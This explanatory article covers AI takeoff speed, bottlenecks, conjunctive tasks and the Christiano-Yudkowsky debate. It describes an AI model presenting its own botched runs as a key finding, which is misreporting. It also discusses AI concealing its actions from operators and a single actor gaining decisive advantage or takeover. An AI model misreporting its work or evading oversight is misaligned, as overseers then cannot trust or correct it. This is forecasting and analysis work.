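# Whether powerful AI capabilities arrive in steps, and how bottlenecks affect the timing of takeoff

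## What the question is and what its terms mean

In writing about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Takeoff speed refers to how long this period lasts. Forecasters disagree about its length because they disagree about how AI's effects will grow. Some expect AI systems to do a growing fraction of a complex task, such as automating research or winning a military advantage, for years before any system does all of it. Others expect little effect until a system meets the last requirement for such a task, and a large effect soon after. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has defended the gradual view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the subject, has defended the abrupt view.

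A team that has met nineteen of a project's twenty requirements may have 95 percent of the result it wanted, nothing, or some amount in between, and the number of requirements met doesn't determine which. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), gives examples of this range from production. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Garments with slight flaws sell at half price. A company can fail because of bad marketing even if its product design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

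Kremer measured a worker's skill at a task as the average percentage of a product's full value that remains when that worker does the task. A skill of 95 percent can describe someone who ruins one product in twenty and does the rest perfectly, or someone who takes 5 percent off the value of every product. Kremer's model treats these workers alike, which is reasonable for a firm that makes thousands of units and cares only about average output. The difference matters for a project attempted only once, such as a single shuttle launch, because the first worker has a one-in-twenty chance of ruining it, while the second is certain to reduce its value by 5 percent.

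A task is conjunctive if it succeeds only when every one of its requirements is met. The shuttle launch was conjunctive, whereas making a shirt is not, because a flawed shirt can still sell at half price. Kremer's model is close to conjunctive. A worker who always fails at one task reduces the value of the whole product to zero, and the firm can't fix this by assigning more workers of the same quality to that task, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. In the model, the better a firm's workers are at the first nineteen tasks, the more the firm gains from a better worker at the twentieth. Progress on the early requirements may therefore produce nothing that anyone can sell, but it still raises the value of meeting the missing one.

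A bottleneck is the requirement or input that limits the whole, so that improving the others adds little. *Superintelligence 6*, from Katja Grace's 2014 online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10 percent faster, and its staff spend about half a percent of their working hours on searches. The staff then save 0.05 percent of their time, and the company's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. The bottleneck is the rest of their work, which is no faster. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) makes a similar point about growth in general. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, so the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these bottlenecks.

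Jones adds that harm need not be delayed in the same way, since one broken link can ruin a chain. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This is right about the victim's chain, but the attack is also a task with its own requirements, and how early the danger arrives depends on how many of those an attacker still has to meet.

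### Two meanings of "gradual"

When people say that AI is taking over a task gradually, they may mean that AI can do a growing share of the task's steps, or that the steps it can do deliver a growing share of the task's final value. The share of steps can rise smoothly for years while the share of value stays near zero. Partial credit, a score or value given for completing some of the steps, often hides this gap, because a partly finished task can earn points on a test even if a customer would pay nothing for it.

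Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found this gap when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on regular staff tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, against the requirements that a human employee would have to satisfy. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The score does not show that the models were 65 percent of the way to doing the work, since they may have met the easier requirements. They proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output length so low that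 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer systems the following month, and none of the six met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Hong, Burnham and Bye allow that unfinished work can help if a person finds and fixes each mistake. So the value of meeting nineteen requirements out of twenty depends partly on whether someone else can meet the twentieth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will all do the remaining tenth. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, explains when this would be good news. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can give more care to strategy, which improves the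 whole service. It would be less good news if demand for legal work stayed the same, because fewer lawyers could do it all. In either case, the system has a large effect before it can do the whole job. The same system may have almost no effect where no person can do the missing part, either because the work moves too fast or because nobody knows how.

Benchmarks record different kinds of progress. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes two with opposite scoring rules. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional assignments with several steps. OpenAI also reported that Astra passed at more than twice Fable's rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments in which one material factual error, such as an invented citation,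 reduces a submission's score on the main measure to zero. The two tests cover different work, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the scoring. Still, a rule that gives no credit after one material error will tend to turn small differences in reliability into large differences in the number of finished jobs.

Economic models of automation reach a related result. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among essential tasks. They find that firms automate in discrete jumps, sometimes adopting several tools at once, even when the quality of the tools improves smoothly, because automating one task changes what the firm gains from automating the next. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the jump comes from the order of the work. Automating a step is worthwhile when AI can also handle the neighbouring steps in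 one unbroken block, so the gains arrive only once AI is good enough to make longer blocks worthwhile. These theoretical results show that smooth improvement can produce sudden adoption, but they don't establish how often this happens.

Jumps in single tasks do not produce a jump in the whole economy, because AI becomes able to do different tasks at different dates. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, counts a project only if human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best system's share rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in eight months. Although each project either passes or fails, the overall share follows a steep curve instead of jumping all at once. An abrupt takeoff would require either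 one very large task that depends on a requirement met late, or a great many tasks that depend on the same late requirement.

### How fast is fast

Bostrom uses "takeoff" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which far exceeds the human level. *Superintelligence* defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. The duration determines which responses are feasible, since a legislature could act during a takeoff that lasts decades but not one that lasts an afternoon. Some later writers call a takeoff of a few years "slow" where Bostrom would call it moderate, so it is safer to state the length of time.

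Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. *Superintelligence 6* summarises his argument, which treats the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Effort should rise when human-level AI attracts money and attention, and again after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Recalcitrance might be very low if a single last insight arrives when much else is ready, as in the example of the project with twenty requirements. Grace did not find the argument as a whole convincing. One participant in the reading group objected that a final key insight of this kind seems to occur rarely on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any project.

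Takeoff can mean growth in what AI systems can do (capability takeoff) or growth in their effects on the world (impact takeoff). Effects usually lag behind abilities because firms take years to reorganise their work and people hesitate to hand decisions to machines. But effects can also grow faster than abilities, for example if a developer keeps its systems in-house for a long time and then releases them all at once, or if a system gains the one missing ability it needed to be useful.

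### Leads and decisive advantage

A lead is the time between one actor completing a task and the next actor completing it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scores about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. A lead of that length would matter little in a takeoff that lasted decades, but in one that lasted a few weeks, the leader would finish before the follower had started.

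At most, a lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete domination of the world. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants tried to estimate how large a jump this would take, starting from the claim that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too strong, because the team might only need to overcome a narrower target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. They disagreed about what the task requires, which affects how near to complete a given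 system is. Grace also noted that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast.

A short lead can also become a long one. A report from the research organisation RAND models a leading and a following economy to examine when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting limit on the follower's ability to compete. The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in the quality of their technology, how intensively they deploy it, and their hardware.

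### Software, physical work and four questions

How long rivals need, and how long the last requirement takes, depends a good deal on whether the task is mostly software or mostly physical. A mostly software task has a product that is easy to copy and quick to test. A programmer can run a new version, see it fail and run another within the hour. A mostly physical task involves scarce materials, slow tests or construction. Bostrom's survey of ways to raise intelligence includes both kinds. Genetic enhancement of people can go no faster than children grow up, while a machine that can read might get through much of the internet quickly. Emulating a whole human brain on a computer would start as a mostly physical task, because scanning the brain requires a great deal of equipment. Once one emulation was running, improving it would largely mean editing software.

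The writer Kevin Kelly objected to Bostrom that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because progress would soon have to wait for slower physical processes. Anthropic partly agrees. Its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes many of AI's potential benefits, including faster laboratory research, as dependent on AI's ability to act in the physical world. The company also reports substantial advances in controlling robots, so the boundary between cognitive and physical work is moving. The two also overlap, since software needs chips and electricity, and a construction project needs plans and calculations.

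Whether the gradual or the abrupt picture fits a particular task comes down to four questions.

1. What does the task require? A list of steps is only a start, because some requirements have substitutes and others, like Kremer's good chef, do not.

2. What is a partial result worth? The answer has to name who would use the result and who, if anyone, could finish it. A test score is weak evidence here unless the graders applied the user's own standard.

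3. Which requirement came last, and why? "Last" means last to be met, which may differ from last in the order of work. In Kremer's example Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt added the face and hands, so the hardest part came at the end. In research the hard part may come at the very beginning, in the choice of a hypothesis. The delay may come from a missing idea, a scarce material or a test that nobody can hurry.

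4. How long did rivals take to follow? If they had already met most of the requirements themselves, and the last one was an idea that they could copy, the lead may be short however dramatic the first success. If the last requirement was a factory, they have to build one too.

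## The argument over whether a nearly complete system does nearly as much

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI that far exceeds human ability, and neither expects the final stage to take decades. They disagree about the system just before the most powerful one, which lacks only a little of what its successor has. Christiano expects this system to do nearly as much as its successor, while Yudkowsky thinks it could do almost nothing. The fullest statement of the disagreement is from September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through an essay of Christiano's section by section and then argued about it in an online chat.

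### Christiano's argument and its test

The essay came from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, and its main argument runs as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power.
3. So the incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that AI has already changed visibly.

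The claim that a worse version comes first rests on the fact that, for most things people try to make, a slightly worse version is easier to work out. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will make it first. Christiano also applied this argument to investment. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a less capable one that would still transform the world, and could have earned enormous profits in the meantime.

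Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, extends the rule to other speeds, so that whenever the economy doubles in some number of years, it should already have finished a doubling that took at most four times as long. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent now, so even the "slow" outcome would mean faster world growth than any in living memory. Christiano has put the chance of the fast outcome at about 30 percent.

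World output is a convenient measure because it should move with other large effects, including military ones. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that it can miss gradual progress in AI, because the AI-driven part of the economy can accelerate smoothly and still be too small to affect the total until just before it takes over.

Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of world output and the rest grows by 3 percent a year. If AI's part triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins after a little over four years. By then output has already more than doubled over the previous four years, so takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test. If AI's part grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins after about thirteen months, when output is only a quarter larger than it was four years earlier, so takeoff counts as fast. Output grows without a jump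 in both cases. Christiano's test therefore measures impact takeoff, and it can give a fast result even if capability takeoff has been perfectly steady.

### Why a last requirement might not matter much

Christiano considered several ways in which meeting one last requirement could cause a jump. One is that general intelligence might depend on a "secret sauce", a single idea without which a system achieves little. He replied that technologies have rarely worked this way, and that past AI applications, which seem the closest comparison, have depended relatively little on key insights.

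A related worry concerns universality, the ability to learn anything given enough time. A system just short of that threshold might be permanently limited, while one just past it could keep improving indefinitely. Christiano answered that if universality is so useful, designers will accept higher costs and slower systems to get it as early as they can. The first universal systems would then be slow and weak, and would improve from there.

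The objection closest to the bottleneck problem is that people who still do 1 percent of a process may limit the speed of the whole, so full automation might suddenly multiply output. Christiano expected that by the time people leave a process, they will be improving its output modestly rather than holding it back sharply. A firm that could produce a hundred times as much without its slowest employee would have a strong reason to remove that employee early, even if quality suffered a little. This reply works where a firm can trade some quality for speed. It is weaker where the human step has no substitute, like the good chef in Kremer's model, or where the law requires a person.

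All of these replies assume that people will optimise AI for usefulness. Christiano used the same assumption to explain the most awkward precedent, the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment that humans have, but no comparable technology. Christiano argued that this is because evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful. Something can change slowly by the measure a process optimises and very quickly by a measure it does not optimise. Companies will select AI for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

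### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky mostly accepts that a slightly worse system comes first. The University of Chicago had an almost-critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only an hour before. With hindsight someone can always find a precursor, so the existence of one tells us little about how much warning the world gets. Yudkowsky mainly disputes the premise that the precursor has almost as much effect.

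One objection is that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the later system's ability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing techniques, but it broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano replied that this is what happens when a field passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory. The jump in performance followed a jump in spending and amounted to only a few years of progress at the old rate. He doesn't expect a similar jump in a field where companies have already spent enormous sums and made the easy improvements. This is a good reply as long as spending rises smoothly, and Christiano said the two views would be closer together if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

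Yudkowsky did not accept Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzees either. He argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, it added a modest number of genes to an ape and got a creature that could eventually master nuclear physics, metallurgy and spaceflight. Some small changes in design must therefore unlock many abilities at once. The precedent does establish that such changes exist, but it doesn't show whether engineers looking for useful systems will find one late and suddenly, or will first find many weaker designs worth selling. Christiano's point about optimisation is a reason to expect these weaker designs, though it doesn't describe them, and Yudkowsky complained that nobody defending the gradual view had described one concretely.

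A small difference in ability can also make a large difference in effect. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that can hide everything can act. Rules and institutions can create similar thresholds. If regulators take years to approve a vaccine, designing it in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, and the large gains must wait for an AI that can get around the approval process. Christiano, however, thought it unlikely that the whole world would refuse to use better factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment.

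Yudkowsky also asked for historical precursors whose effect was proportionate to how complete they were. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no earlier company with most of Amazon's ideas now has a tenth of its market value. These examples show that the second premise isn't a law of technology. But few people were competing to build Bitcoin, which was a small project, whereas Christiano's claim concerns things that many people are trying hard to make. Bitcoin also took years after its launch to become large, so completing the invention had no sudden effect on the world.

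### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's sharpest objection concerns AI that improves AI. Christiano had written that mediocre self-improvement will come before excellent self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. If the factor is 0.999, a burst of fissions shrinks to about one part in 22,000 after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, only 0.2 percent higher, the burst grows about 22,000-fold. If AI research has a similar threshold, a mediocre self-improver could come only a month or even an hour before an excellent one, and have very little effect.

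The same arithmetic also partly supports Christiano's view. Suppose an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, as human researchers keep supplying ideas. Below the threshold, the reaction multiplies that supply tenfold at a factor of 0.9, a hundredfold at 0.99 and a thousandfold at 0.999. So as AI approaches the threshold, people should see a growing boost to human research, if the factor rises slowly enough for anyone to notice. Growth just above the threshold is also slow unless each generation is short. The outcome for AI depends on how quickly the factor rises and how long each round of improvement takes, and the comparison with a reactor cannot determine either.

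In the chat, Christiano argued that improvement by AI should overtake improvement by people when the two are about equally fast. It would be strange for AI to stay behind people until it could double its ability in ten seconds, when it could have overtaken them once it could do so in a year. His milestone is when people and AI together make progress in AI twice as fast as people would alone. Doubling the speed again might take six months, and the next doubling three. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into one year. Christiano's gradual takeoff therefore also ends in an explosion, but with a year or so in which AI research is visibly accelerating.

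Yudkowsky asked what has to double, and whether a field would reach the milestone if AI sped up every part of research except journal editors' approval of papers. Christiano answered that the milestone refers to total output "given the actual realistic level of bottlenecking that occurs in practice". A system that does nineteen of twenty research steps but leaves the pace of the field unchanged would not count.

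This makes the prediction clear but also vulnerable to bottlenecks. Christiano acknowledged that if a human gatekeeper came to limit everything, the milestone would never arrive and the prediction would be wrong. Christiano also thought an abrupt takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. So on Christiano's account too, a last requirement can produce a jump if progress in AI doesn't gradually weaken it.

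### Hanson and the many parts of ability

The economist Robin Hanson has defended a more gradual view than Christiano's. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which Hanson told Yudkowsky to expect something like the agricultural or industrial revolution. Over decades or centuries, different people would improve different technologies, and each technology would help others invent the next, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. On this view, ability consists of many parts, and no single part is worth a great deal. No one holds all of them, so ability spreads across many actors.

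Yudkowsky thinks events have refuted Hanson, and cites AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. GPT-3 is the strongest example, because one training method gave it a wide range of skills that nobody had built separately. But it doesn't count against Christiano, whose argument requires only that each system be somewhat more useful than the last. A general method can improve steadily, and several companies can use it at once. Yudkowsky admitted that progress between 2015 and 2020 had been more abrupt than even he had expected. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views had, if anything, done badly at predicting those years.

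### Whether one actor can pull ahead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture and supposed that the future will be like the industrial revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world. This challenged an inference people often make, that no one can gain a decisive strategic advantage in a gradual takeoff because rivals with slightly worse systems will always be close behind.

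Kokotajlo began with military history, arguing that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If thirty years was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is ten to a hundred times as fast, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leading project doesn't need to produce more innovations than everyone else combined, because it can use everything others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research would, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

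As Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the argument was mistaken because a lead in ideas is not the same as a lead in time. Suppose a project has secret discoveries that would take its rivals three years to match at the ordinary pace of research. Once everyone works ten times as fast, the rivals can match them in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need discoveries that would take thirty years at the ordinary pace.

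Kokotajlo compared rival projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If public research supplies 90 percent of the leader's new ideas, that research acts like a strong wind behind both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that when progress comes from many places, a strong automatic force works against any project gaining a decisive advantage.

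Even after the correction, Kokotajlo thought that if a company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight a government if it can take control of one through lobbying and activism that AI makes more effective. The model also leaves an issue unresolved. If dominance requires a fixed stock of extra ideas, as one commenter suggested, then the time lead an actor needs and the time lead it has both shrink as research speeds up. The outcome then depends on whether the leader's stock of secret ideas keeps growing, which depends on how much of the world's research it does itself.

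John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, wrote a story about the physical and social obstacles that an actor with such a lead would still face. In it, an AI explains to its impatient owner why taking over the world would take at least fifteen years. The AI can replace call centres, most of the media and the software industry within a few years, and make trillions of dollars. But it needs five years to dominate the media and five more to control most government policy. Its instructions still have to pass through layers of managers who distort them, and copies of the AI that learn different things stop coordinating with one another.

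Physical work takes longest. Designing a workable fusion power plant would take at least two years, because experiments would speed up by less than a factor of ten, and building it would take more time. Replacing human workers with robots requires factories, supply chains and power, so for at least ten years it would be cheaper to keep employing people.

Wentworth does not believe this story, which explores what would happen if thinking were not the main constraint. In that case, an AI that cannot yet take over the world is already worth trillions of dollars, as Christiano would expect. Yudkowsky would reject the assumption, since a good enough AI might find a way around the human managers and the slow factories.

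A lead could also become permanent without any final breakthrough. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses RAND's model of a leading and a following economy to show how. The title refers to an early lead in AI that feeds on itself until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter. This can happen when better AI helps build better AI. It can also happen when the leader learns from wide use of AI how to improve it, and the improved AI is then used more widely. The lead widens if this loop is stronger than the forces that let the follower catch up, even if each technical advance eventually leaks out. A shortage of chips and data centres slows the leader but doesn't necessarily help the follower, because a richer leader can spend more on hardware and the follower then can't afford enough to catch up.

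Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions. The gap between leader and follower kept widening in roughly four runs out of five. The leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within twenty years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. About 96 percent of those extreme cases involved AI whose improvement feeds on itself. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the assumptions Sytsma chose. The number that governs this feedback was drawn evenly from between -0.3 and 0.5, so in more than 60 percent of draws it was positive, meaning that a technological lead fuels its own growth. The model also assumes that AI can do all human work. Its more informative result is that about 4 percent of the extreme cases arose without this feedback, almost all through reinvestment in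 hardware, and that these developed more slowly and gave the follower more time to respond.

### What would tell the views apart

World output is a poor test of this disagreement, since it might confirm Yudkowsky's view only when it is too late to matter. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone. Christiano thought it very likely that AI would first produce a year of 10 percent growth, which Yudkowsky thought would be hard to achieve. They noticed that Yudkowsky could not collect on a bet about this before the world ended.

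They also discussed a bet on Codex, OpenAI's then-new coding model. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by five years of stagnation or by a sudden leap. Steady progress in coding therefore favours Christiano, who predicted it, but only somewhat, because it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view.

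AI research offers a better test, because the two views imply different outcomes there before the dangerous stage. The test requires measuring the share of research steps that AI does and how fast AI systems improve overall for a given amount of computing power and money. If the pace of improvement rises along with the share, and doubles a year or more before it becomes explosive, Christiano is right about the case that matters most. If AI does nearly all of the steps for years while the pace hardly changes, and the pace then multiplies within weeks of AI taking over some last step, the second premise is false.

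When a system has a large effect, it also helps to know how much people had spent on it and what the best system of a year earlier could do. Christiano would be surprised by a system worth far more than it cost to develop, in a field where others were already investing heavily. Leads are a separate question, and the measurement to watch is the gap in months between the first and second projects. According to Kokotajlo's correction, this gap should shrink as research accelerates. If it holds steady or grows, the leader is getting most of its progress from work that its rivals cannot see.

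## The arithmetic of conjunctive tasks, bottlenecks and leads

Part of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about arithmetic. Simple formulas give the chance of finishing a task with many requirements, how much one slow part holds back a process, and the likely gap between two rivals. The formulas assume, among other things, that steps succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue of real tasks.

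### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task. The task then succeeds with probability p^n. With 20 steps, a system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes about 1 percent of its tasks. At 90 percent per step it finishes 12 percent, at 95 percent it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. The improvement from 95 to 99 percent would look small on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the share of tasks the system finishes.

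This supports the abrupt view less than it appears to. To go from finishing 10 percent of 20-step tasks to finishing 90 percent, a system must cut its error rate per step from about 11 percent to about half a percent, roughly a 20-fold reduction. A task with 2,000 steps requires error rates a hundred times lower, but the reduction is still about 20-fold. If engineers halve the error rate every seven months, the change takes about two and a half years in both cases. Extra steps therefore delay success without making it much more sudden. For success to jump, error rates would have to fall much faster than this, or the task would need to have a requirement that systems cannot meet at all until some particular advance.

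Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps a system can complete at a given success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). At 99 percent accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it has an even chance of completing 693. Gains in accuracy that look smaller and smaller on short tests can therefore produce steady exponential growth in the length of the tasks a system can complete.

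Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the results well. Under this rule, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of completing a one-day task has a one-in-four chance of completing a two-day task. An agent's 99 percent horizon would be about a seventieth of its 50 percent horizon. If horizons double every seven months, as METR had found, systems would become 99 percent reliable at a given length about four years after they first have an even chance at it, so the first successes would give years of warning.

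The product rule is a reasonable first approximation for language models. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three types of curve relating success to task length, and the type with the same form as p^n fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed abruptly.

The chance of failure per step is not always constant, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as words were called out. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model in this experiment had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models that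 reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes an analysis in which Gus Hamilton found that failure becomes less likely per minute on longer tasks. The two curves that best fit the data give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of 20, and the data do not show which curve is right.

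Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the failure rate may seem to fall with task length only because tasks vary in difficulty, even if the rate is constant for every task. If agents fail at half of the tasks at a rate of 10 percent per minute and at the other half at 1 percent per minute, average success is 64 percent for ten-minute tasks and 48 percent for twenty-minute ones. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success on the twenty-minute tasks would be 64 percent squared, or about 40 percent.

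Running the same task several times can help separate the two explanations. When Zhao did this with METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising rate, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. So for a task that someone can attempt only once, neither the average success rate nor the shape of the curve is a safe guide to very high reliability.

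### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers argued about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow, and the argument centred on the product rule. The models involved are now obsolete, but the dispute is still the clearest example of how a scoring method can make steady progress look like a jump.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored near zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until scores jumped at the version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The researchers found a similar pattern in dozens of abilities. They also noted that giving credit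 only for an exact match could make gradual improvement look like emergence.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this possibility their main explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives a point only if all five digits are right. A model with a 50 percent chance of getting each digit right scores 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. This formula assumes that the digits are independent. The authors acknowledged that real digits are not, but the formula reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

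*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by how many changes each would need to be correct. Scores then improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. Testing on more problems also showed that the small models scored slightly above chance, which the original tests were too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The gaps between model sizes may also have contributed to the jumps, since the researchers had only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

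Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that an exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is of little use to them. Wei also pointed out that nobody had yet used a smooth measure to predict when a jump would come. One of the tasks, converting phonetic spelling, had a sharp bend even on a smooth measure.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepted that the choice of scoring method can create a jump in scores, but argued that such jumps are not always illusory. An athlete in training may jump only a little higher each month, yet go from nearly always hitting a one-metre hurdle to nearly always clearing it. Many real tasks are like the hurdle because they require a long chain of reasoning in which one mistake can ruin everything after it. People may also not know how to divide a task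 into steps until someone has solved it, so they cannot measure progress on those steps in advance.

Later work supported parts of both positions. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on reasoning problems and found that scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation, then rose suddenly. The researchers could use the smaller models' results to predict how well the larger ones would do on every step except the last. For some of the problems the last step was a simple division, so they attributed the jump to errors accumulating across the steps. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) found that trained models' scores jumped on tasks where several parts of an answer had to be right at once, but rose gradually on tasks with one part.

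Other researchers found jumps that did not depend on how the tests were scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice exams throughout training. Their performance began to improve once their error at predicting text fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured by the probability they gave to the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained to add fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not, even on a continuous measure of error.

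Some jumps come from the scoring and some from the models. When a partial result is useless to the user, an all-or-nothing score is the right one for studying the timing of takeoff, and a jump in that score has real effects. Steady progress on the individual steps can still give warning of the jump, if someone has identified and measured those steps.

### Trying again

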